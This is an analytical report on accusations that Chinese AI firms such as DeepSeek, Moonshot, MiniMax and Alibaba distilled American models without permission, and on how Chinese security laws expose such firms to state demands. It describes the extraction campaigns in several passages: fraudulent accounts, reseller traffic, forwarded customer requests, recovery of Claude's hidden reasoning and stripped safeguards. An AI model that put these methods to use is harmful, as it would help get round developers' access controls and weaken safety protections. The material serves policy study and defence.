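# Are Chinese AI firms that copy foreign models more exposed to state direction than their rivals?

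## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

Several Chinese companies make AI models that compete with the best American ones. American laboratories and officials accuse some of them of training those models on the answers of American models without permission. The same critics argue that the Chinese government can demand these companies' data, set what their models may say and steer their business. They conclude from the two charges that limits on American developers will send customers to suppliers that depend more heavily on a state.

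OpenAI (2025), the American company behind ChatGPT, made an early and unusually complete version of the argument in a proposal to the White House for a national AI plan. It called the Chinese firm DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It wrote that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data, and that the Communist Party could compel the firm to manipulate its models to cause harm. It also complained that AI laws in individual American states are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and that this gives China an advantage. The argument may be right, but it needs support from people with less to gain, because OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and used the same document to ask for relief from those state laws.

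### The companies

Five Chinese firms matter most here. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025, when it released its R1 model. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023 whose investors include Alibaba, makes Kimi. MiniMax, another start-up, also makes its own models. Z.ai, known as Zhipu in China, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Their main American rivals are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini). Anthropic has accused all five Chinese firms of copying from Claude.

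The three American companies also compete with one another, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that they share information about suspected copying through an industry non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. When one company backs up another's accusation, it does so as a partner with the same interest.

### Frontier models and distillation

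A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do varied tasks, such as writing software, translating a contract and explaining a medical term. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" in much this sense. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to build it. The frontier moves as models improve, so a firm that matches last year's best model has not necessarily reached it.

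Distillation means training one model, the student, on answers from another model, the teacher. Suppose a developer asks the teacher for the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. The teacher writes out the division and answers 72 kilometres per hour. The developer stores the question and the worked answer as a pair. During training, software feeds the question to the student and adjusts the student's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the teacher's answer more likely. Each pair has almost no effect by itself, but training on many thousands of pairs with well-chosen problems can pass on a skill.

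*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a real case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model, and used a second OpenAI model to translate them. This produced 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They needed to collect o1's answers only once and never needed a copy of the model. A customer can therefore copy some of a model's abilities even if the company keeps the model on its own servers.

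Developers can use a teacher model for more than generating answers for a student model to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also describes developers using the teacher to create practice tasks, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts. A student can be trained on grades without being given the teacher's own solutions, so comparing the two models' wording could miss the connection.

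Whether distillation is proper depends on permission. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers customers tools to do this. But OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict the training of competing systems without its consent, as AsiaOne reports. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher model's terms of use; accusers call it "illicit" or "adversarial".

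The US and Chinese governments both accept distillation as a technique, but disagree about what particular firms did and whether it was wrong. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, who praised "legitimate" distillation but objected to covert, industrial-scale copying. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes China's commerce ministry, which called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use and said the US accusations were groundless.

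### Who built the model, and who runs it

People use AI models in two main ways. They can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, then run and alter them. They can also use a hosted service, where the model stays on someone else's servers and is reached through an app, a website or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Chinese AI development is organised around openness, while the top American models are proprietary.

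The difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights matters a good deal for government influence. The operator of a hosted service receives every question its users type and can change the model at any time. A developer that publishes weights gives up both powers over the copies that other people run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, point out that the developer can neither observe how people use such a model nor recall it. Users can also remove its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with serious harm.

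A German hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to the developer. But any behavior the developer trained into the model comes with the download and remains until someone finds and removes it.

A model and its operator can also come from different countries. CNAS notes that the big American cloud companies offer DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot models to their customers, and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure helps those models spread. "Chinese AI" may mean a Chinese model, a Chinese operator, or both, and a government's reach differs in each case.

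### State direction and exposure

State direction is a government's power, by law or by pressure, to make a firm hand over data, control its output or change its plans. Public debate tends to treat these three powers as one.

*Access to data* means obtaining what users type and upload, along with the firm's own records. For example, an agency might order a chatbot's operator to hand over one person's conversations.

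*Control of output* means deciding what a model may generate. It includes open rules about forbidden topics and covert control of the kind OpenAI warned about, in which officials would have a firm alter a model to work against its users.

*Steering of business decisions* is more intrusive and covers which chips the company buys, whose investment it accepts, where it sells, and whether it publishes its weights.

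A firm may be highly exposed to one kind of state direction and fairly safe from another, so proof of one does little to establish the others. Anyone can test a chatbot for political censorship by asking it questions, but a secret demand for data may leave no public trace.

Exposure is how easily a government can direct a firm. Four tests help to measure it:

- **Powers.** What may officials lawfully demand, and what can they extract without a law, through subsidies, licences or a quiet word?
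- **Checks.** Does a court have to approve the demand? Can the firm appeal, or tell the public?
- **Known use.** How often have officials actually done this, as far as anyone outside can tell?
- **Room to say no.** Has any firm turned a demand down, and what happened to it afterwards?

Each of the four tests is misleading on its own. A broad law may go unused, and a government that gets its way through informal requests never has to invoke one. Known use is the hardest test to interpret, because a lack of recorded cases is equally consistent with a restrained government and a secretive one.

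When Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, it based its argument on two of the four tests, the state's powers and a firm's room to refuse. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that firms controlled by authoritarian states face legal requirements to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that these requirements make it hard to resist pressure wherever a firm operates and whatever its staff would prefer. It doesn't discuss checks or count cases. The new rule uses ownership as a proxy for exposure and covers any entity more than half owned by companies from an unsupported region. This is workable for screening customers, but it treats every Chinese firm alike. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another American think tank, sorts state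 ties firm by firm, which is closer to what the four tests require.

### The argument as a chain

Laid out in order, the critics' case has four premises:

1. These Chinese firms copy American models without permission.
2. They are more exposed to state direction than their American rivals are.
3. That exposure makes AI less safe.
4. Restricting the American rivals shifts the market to the Chinese firms.

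The conclusion is that limits on American developers make AI less safe by favouring companies subject to state direction. Whether or not those companies copy foreign models, the conclusion depends on three things: that they are more exposed to state direction than their rivals, that this exposure causes harm, and that the limits shift the market towards them.

Copying a foreign model and being exposed to state direction are separate properties. A Chinese firm that had never queried an American model would face the same laws and officials as one that had sent millions of queries, and an American start-up that distilled Claude through fake accounts would not fall under Beijing's control by doing so. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) keeps the two properties separate by defining illicit distillation by scale, secrecy and lack of authorisation, whoever is responsible.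 CNAS's definition of "adversarial" distillation combines them, because it covers only models for a foreign adversary or for entities under an adversary's jurisdiction or direction. Under that wording the American start-up has done nothing adversarial, and every adversarial distiller is exposed to a foreign state by definition, so the CNAS definition can't be used to test whether copiers are more exposed than other firms.

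Copying still bears on the argument indirectly. It may help to explain how Chinese firms came to offer close substitutes for American models, which makes a market shift more plausible. It could also make a shift less likely, since firms that depend on copying may slow down when the developers they copy do. Copying also raises a separate safety concern. Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign laboratories can feed the copied abilities into military and surveillance systems. Copying would weaken safeguards in any country, but military use depends at least partly on the developer's relations with its government. Kratsios went further in a White House memo, quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, saying that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately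 strip security protocols". Evidence of weak safeguards would not be enough to prove that intent.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence of copying is in the American companies' own logs, which can link accounts and traffic to a particular laboratory. Outsiders cannot inspect those logs, and SCSP labels the resulting counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. An outside audit, a court case or an admission would be stronger evidence. So would public documents, such as the more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other records in the Reuters review. These documents show what people chose to write down, however, and using an American model's output does not always breach its terms. The premise that these firms copy foreign models would be weaker if the suspicious traffic came from resellers' ordinary customers.

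It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. In the clean experiment CNAS describes, researchers would train the same Chinese model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A shrinking gap between Chinese and American models' test scores doesn't show how much copying helped, because good engineering would shrink the gap too. Smaller controlled experiments and candid statements by Chinese engineers can narrow the range of plausible answers.

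The exposure premise says that Chinese firms are more exposed to state direction than their American rivals, so it could be false even if Chinese firms are highly exposed. Comparing Chinese statutes with American ideals would show very little, so the same four tests have to be applied to both countries. The premise would be confirmed if the Chinese state had broader powers over firms, faced weaker checks, had used those powers, and had never been successfully resisted, provided the American record looked clearly better. Examples of Chinese firms ignoring officials and prospering would count against it, as would examples of American firms giving in to comparable pressure.

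To show that exposure to state direction harms safety, a critic has to trace a harm back to that direction. A documented order to tamper with a model would be enough, as would a demand for data that led to a user's arrest. Weak safeguards alone would not, because a firm may skimp on safety to save money or ship sooner. Military use is also ambiguous, because an army can download an open-weight model without asking the developer, whether Chinese or American. The claim that exposure harms safety would be weaker if the state demanded stricter safeguards than firms would have chosen.

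Testing the market premise, that US restrictions move customers to Chinese models, requires usage data from before and after a restriction, ideally with a comparison group of unaffected customers. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, relays the argument that White House limits on American developers may help Chinese ones, and the experts in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) fault Washington for improvising decisions about access to advanced models. But price could also explain the switch. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, writes that American companies are turning to Chinese models to cut costs. If customers with full access to American models switch just as fast as customers without it, the restriction did not cause the switch.

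It also matters whether the limit is a state safety law, an export control (a government limit on selling or transferring technology abroad) or a company's own refusal to serve a country. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) links the absence of OpenAI's products in China to the growth of home-grown models there, but we can infer little from that about how a safety rule in California would affect customers in Brazil. Where customers go when they leave matters too. Some will pick another American supplier, but others may choose a Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud, which gives the Chinese developer a user but not necessarily the user's data.

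## Which Chinese firms have copied foreign models, and did the state play a part?

Almost all the evidence that Chinese firms copied American models comes from their American competitors and the US government. They published it over seven months in 2026, during which the number of accused firms grew from one to eight.

### The accusations

OpenAI was the first to accuse DeepSeek, telling the House Select Committee on China in a memo of 12 February that the firm was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter in private since shortly after DeepSeek released R1. Its evidence was activity on its own service, and the memo mentions "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees", according to a Reuters report carried by The News.

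Eleven days later Anthropic made a similar charge, saying it had counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

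The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Kratsios wrote to federal agencies about industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, most of them based in China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he also planned to share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies. A State Department cable asked diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and, according to TechRadar, mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

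In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of copying its models. SCSP puts the activity at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Over the summer Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, followed on 8 September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six firms of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's xAI. The sixth firm was StepFun, a Shanghai start-up. The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of how these firms develop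 models, which is a much stronger claim than saying that the firms used it.

Two days later Anthropic published its largest set of accusations, against seven firms. The two new names were the phone maker Xiaomi and SenseTime, which is best known for facial recognition.

| Firm | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Period of the September count | Named by NSA, CISA and FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
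| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July | yes |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | yes |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | yes |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | yes |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | no |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused, no count | – | yes |
| SenseTime | – | accused, no count | – | no |
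| StepFun | – | – | – | yes |

The September counts total roughly 190 million exchanges, about four-fifths of them Alibaba's. They are a poor basis for ranking the firms because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged around 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, compared with Moonshot's 250,000. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

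The exchange counts measure how heavily these firms used Claude, and the amount of text that reached a student model could be much smaller. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training, according to Anthropic, so the rest may have only served customers. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

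### How the accusers know

In February, Anthropic gave its fullest explanation of why it attributed the activity to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, claiming high confidence in all three cases. It compared internet addresses, the technical details attached to each request and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the firm, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it checked the timing of the traffic against the firm's published product plans.

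If Anthropic has read its logs correctly, matching the accounts to named employees is good evidence of who used them but weaker evidence of why, since an engineer at DeepSeek might use Claude just to fix code. Anthropic infers the purpose from the pattern of use, in which coordinated accounts send large numbers of nearly identical prompts that all target one narrow skill.

That inference is easier to accept for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges than for DeepSeek's 150,000. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, suggested that DeepSeek's small count might be closer to what every AI company does. That objection was reasonable when he wrote it in July, but it is much weaker now that Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek, collected in two weeks, is 80 times larger.

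Resellers make it harder to tell which firm sent a request. Chinese firms cannot buy Claude directly, so they often go through resellers, and Anthropic reports that some of these mix laboratories' traffic with that of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts Anthropic tied to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. How the total splits between firms is therefore probably less certain than it looks.

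The September charge against MiniMax depends on a longer inference. Anthropic says that MiniMax owns a reseller through a shell company, and that the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. It concludes that MiniMax set up the business to harvest training data. That may well be right, but a firm that only wanted to profit from selling forbidden American models would offer the same models.

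Anthropic also supports export controls on chips. It argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them, because copying on this scale takes advanced chips and because copied progress makes the controls look less effective than they are. This policy interest doesn't make the logs false, but it would make a neutral check very useful.

It is also unclear whether the companies and the government are independent sources. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, and Kratsios promised to share intelligence with the companies. When the agencies and Anthropic name the same firms, they may be relying partly on the same evidence.

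The agencies' advisory also leaves some details unexplained. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 and say that it contributed to the R1 and V3 models. Yet their list of the models DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated its models after their first release, so the agencies may only have been careless with the dates. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

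They also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic is better placed to know, and its account two days later doesn't obviously match. In the ten-day sample it describes, the vast majority of Moonshot's forwarded requests went to Opus, a different line of Claude models. The attempt on Fable that it describes was made by Z.ai, which gave up.

Some evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. The Reuters document review in AsiaOne found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, which helped them train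 a smaller model to organise such work. Both groups published under their own names, which suggests that they weren't ashamed of the method. The Alibaba paper shows that the company's researchers treated American output as ordinary training material, but a paper about small Qwen models can't confirm a secret campaign of 151 million exchanges.

DeepSeek's publications are less helpful. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, told the House committee that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve R1. That data need not have come from an American model.

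The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Z.ai missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' improving safeguards against distillation. This account is further evidence that Z.ai was distilling American models, because such safeguards could hardly slow a firm that wasn't. But it comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

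The combined evidence makes it very likely that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all trained on American models' answers without permission. The charges against Xiaomi and SenseTime come only from Anthropic, and those against StepFun only from the three agencies.

### Is it theft?

American accusers often call the copying stealing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, did so in the headline *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). People who have looked at the law are more careful. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee, described the companies' complaint as a breach of their terms of service, "i.e. a contractual violation". AsiaOne states flatly that distillation is not illegal.

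Sokhansanj considers the alternatives under American law. Copyright doesn't fit, because a distiller never sees the model's software code and machine-written text has no human author to own it. Patents don't fit either, since collecting answers does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade-secret law comes closest, but it protects only information that is kept secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

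Sokhansanj allowed one exception, for distillers who obtain a model's full hidden reasoning (the working it produces before it answers), but he wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. In September Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others, had done it, recovering reasoning that Claude normally shows only in summary. If a court accepted Anthropic's account, a trade-secret claim would look considerably stronger than it did to Sokhansanj.

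How the firms got access is a separate legal problem. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who use a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and since then breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate it. Sokhansanj thinks a user who returns under a false identity after the company has cut off access might still be liable.

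Anthropic says that people typically open these accounts with stolen login details and pay for them with stolen credit cards. Using a stolen card is a crime whatever the thief does with Claude's answers. But the thief may be the reseller, and a laboratory that buys from a reseller may not know about the theft.

American lawmakers appear to think existing law is inadequate. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions against distillers. A writer at Just Security wants the government to start by putting the laboratories on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. A narrower proposal in War on the Rocks would sanction firms for large-scale fraud but not for distillation itself, because much of the industry relies on it. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had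 blacklisted nobody over distillation by mid-October.

China's government denies wrongdoing. Its Washington embassy called the April memorandum "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 9 September, the day after the agencies' advisory, a commerce ministry spokesperson defended distillation, accused Washington of a double standard and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it used the technique as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, Chen and Li report. None of the six firms that the agencies named responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

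The ministry's answer is a sound defence of distillation as a technique, but the accusers already accept that the technique is legitimate. In Chen and Li's account, the answer doesn't address their complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of service. The ministry had also claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. Chen and Li report this claim without naming any of the companies, so it is less well supported than the charges it was meant to answer.

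The accusation of a double standard is better supported. Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Mahmood lists xAI among the American companies that have accused Chinese firms of the same thing. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, also says that American firms have used such methods on each other, and considers their legality ambiguous. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission.

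Scale and secrecy set the Chinese campaigns apart, but part of the secrecy follows from Anthropic's own rules. An American company that wants Claude's answers can open an account in its own name and quietly break the terms afterwards. A Chinese company can't open an account, so it has to disguise itself before it can use Claude at all. Fake accounts show that a firm meant to get round the ban, but they would look much the same whether it wanted training data or only a good coding assistant.

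### Did the state know, approve or give orders?

A government can be involved in copying to different degrees. It may know that firms are copying, or it may tolerate the practice, meaning that it knows, could stop it and does nothing. It may also encourage copying with money or favourable policies, or order firms to do it. Only an order, or encouragement so strong that a firm would not dare ignore it, would amount to state direction.

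The American agencies make the weakest claim of these. Their summary says the firms acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness", and a later passage says the industry turned to distillation "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". They give no reasons for either statement. The Next Web pointed out this cautious wording in a document that is otherwise very specific.

Some press reports make stronger claims than their sources. According to CyberScoop, the agencies said that Beijing's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it, which goes beyond the two sentences on awareness. Axios wrote in April of "China-backed actors", although the memorandum's phrase was "principally based in China". A firm can be based in a country without its government's backing, and the claim that copying is a state project depends on ignoring that difference.

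Beijing knew about the copying by July 2026 at the latest, so its awareness in September shows little. Anthropic had made its accusations public in February, and at talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the harvesting of American models' output could amount to theft of intellectual property, three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters. It would be more revealing to learn whether Chinese officials knew in 2024 and 2025, when the earliest campaigns began, but the agencies say only that those officials "likely" did.

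Chinese officials' remarks in Chengdu are the best evidence that the state tolerates distillation. According to an American official, they defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from one party to a dispute, and China's internet regulator, the CAC, did not respond to Reuters, but it fits what the Chinese commerce ministry said publicly two months later. The tolerance may have limits, since a Chinese regulator has inquired into DeepSeek and Moonshot.

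The state openly encourages distillation as a technique. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models. The aim is to make AI cheap enough for factories, and a firm could do this by distilling a large Chinese model into a small one. In the documents Reuters reviewed, the government never told companies to distil American models.

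That finding is limited because an official who wanted firms to copy Claude would be unlikely to say so in a public policy paper. The review makes an open national campaign implausible, but it cannot exclude private requests to founders. Officials who promote distillation, knowing that many of the best answers to train on come from foreign models, may not need to make such requests.

Still, some of Anthropic's findings count against the idea of a state-run operation. Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including those of a user whom Anthropic judges likely to belong to the Chinese military. This person had uploaded surveillance footage of one individual, taken from a collection covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city police force, including a tool that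 checked people's movements against police records by national identity number.

These users believed they were using a Chinese model, but the two firms sent the users' material to an American company, which read enough of it to describe it in public. A security service running the copying would have had every reason to prevent that. One part of the state may not have known what another was doing, but the simplest explanation is that the two companies cut corners and exposed their customers' material, including that of state employees.

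State censorship also seems to have influenced what DeepSeek copied. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. DeepSeek could have done this without any official mentioning Claude, because a firm that has to keep its chatbot within political limits needs training examples of how to do it.

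## What can Chinese law make an AI firm hand over or do?

Chinese officials can use general security laws to demand data or help from an AI firm. These laws apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba as they do to any other company operating in China. Four laws and one set of regulations matter most. They differ in who may make a demand and what a firm risks by refusing, but none requires officials to get a court's permission first.

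### What the laws require

The best-known law is the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in 2017 and last revised in April 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China* (2018). Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as Tanner (2017) translates it in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies, which are the Ministry of State Security, the police and military intelligence, seek whatever help they need from the organisations and citizens concerned. The Chinese verb for seeking help can mean either "demand", as Tanner translates it, or "request", as in the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

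Intelligence officers can also question people, read their files, and commandeer communications equipment and buildings. They must follow state regulations but don't need approval from anyone outside the security system. Anyone who obstructs them faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Tanner points out that the law does not define obstruction, so a company can't be sure that politely declining to help is safe.

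Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations, but a company would struggle to use these protections. Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over one. A company can complain, but possibly only to the agency that made the demand.

The Data Security Law applies more directly to chat records. Under Article 35, the police and state security agencies may obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, and the firms concerned "shall cooperate" (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). Officials must first go through "strict approval procedures", which the law leaves to other state rules. Under Article 48, a firm that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000), and the managers responsible face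 fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

Article 36 bars a firm from giving data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese authorities' approval. The fine can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases, ten times the maximum for refusing the Chinese police, and the firm may lose its licence. The article helps Chinese officials keep data from other governments. It doesn't give those officials any data, although it sometimes appears in lists of the state's powers to take data.

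Under Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 28 before amendments took effect in January 2026), "network operators" must also give the police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance" when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. The quoted wording is from CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre. The term "network operators" covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so it includes any firm that runs a chatbot from China. The law doesn't define the help required. Retrieving one account's records would presumably count, and officials might argue that much more does. The Counterterrorism Law of 2015 specifically requires internet companies to help with decryption in terrorism cases.

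A firm that refuses to give technical help is first ordered to correct its behaviour. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, it faces the same fines as under the Data Security Law. These penalties are in Article 70 of the Japanese translation by JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency. CSET's version omits that article, so readers could wrongly conclude that refusing no longer carries a penalty. The amendments, as reproduced in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), do not repeal the penalties.

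Legislators widened the Counter-Espionage Law in 2023. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include stealing or illegally providing any document or data related to national security, not just state secrets. State security officers investigating espionage can inspect a company's electronic equipment. They can also copy its data if the head of a state security office at city level or above approves. This is the clearest approval rule in any of these laws, though the approving official works for the service making the demand. A firm that refuses to hand over the data faces fines under the Data Security Law. Someone who knows of another person's spying and withholds evidence faces up to ten days in detention.

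Any firm with people, servers or a business in China is exposed to these laws, including foreign firms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), an American government agency, warned that the laws give Beijing more grounds for accessing data that American firms hold in China, and that they may compel those firms' Chinese employees to assist Chinese intelligence services. Apple, for instance, keeps its Chinese customers' iCloud data in Guizhou province, as Geopolitechs notes.

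Regulations on software flaws, in force since September 2021, require a company that discovers a security flaw in its own product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, without being asked. The company may not pass the details to foreign organisations, other than the maker of the affected product. Under Article 62 of the Cybersecurity Law, failing to report brings a warning and then fines of up to 500,000 yuan, or 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally serious.

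Two days is often too short to write and distribute a fix, so the ministry may know about a flaw while users are still vulnerable to it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the flaw reports also reach the Ministry of State Security. An intelligence service with that information could break into a system without asking the firm for anything. The rule clearly covers bugs in an AI company's app or in the software behind its API. Whether it covers a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards is less clear, because the drafters had conventional software in mind.

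The fines for refusing would hardly matter to Alibaba. If a large firm feels it must comply, the more likely reason is the threat of detention and prosecution, or the many other ways officials can hurt its business.

### Is there a general duty to spy?

Tanner saw the National Intelligence Law as a shift from defence to offence, because the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 had mainly obliged companies to help catch foreign spies, whereas the new law obliged them to help China's own. He also noticed that the drafters had softened the law before it passed by removing "enterprises", which a May 2017 version had listed among those who had to assist. The final text mentions only state and party bodies, organisations and citizens. This is unlikely to protect DeepSeek, since a company is an organisation and most of DeepSeek's engineers are Chinese citizens.

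In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the trade specialist Nigel Cory (2026) takes a stronger view, describing an obligation that is "always on", even when nobody is using it. In his view, officials can get whatever foreigners' data a company has already collected for its own purposes, so they don't need to order it to collect any.

The text of Article 7 of China's intelligence law supports a duty to respond to intelligence officers' requests, but it does not instruct firms to go out and spy. Some commentators go well beyond this. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, claims that Article 7 announced a plan to make Chinese citizens and companies steal the world's secrets.

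Cory acknowledges that Jeremy Daum, who edits the website China Law Translate, doubts that Article 7 was meant to make people take an active part in gathering information. If the words "according to law" are a real limit, an agency needs a specific power, such as Article 35 of the Data Security Law, before it can demand anything. Article 7 by itself would then add little more than a general expectation of loyalty.

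Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, made a similar argument when American officials wanted to keep its products out of US networks. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the US telecoms regulator, according to the Financial Times. In the opinion, dated May 2018, Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law gives the government no power to make Huawei plant back doors in its equipment. Huawei then asked Clifford Chance, a large London law firm, to review the opinion. The firm generally agreed with it, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*.

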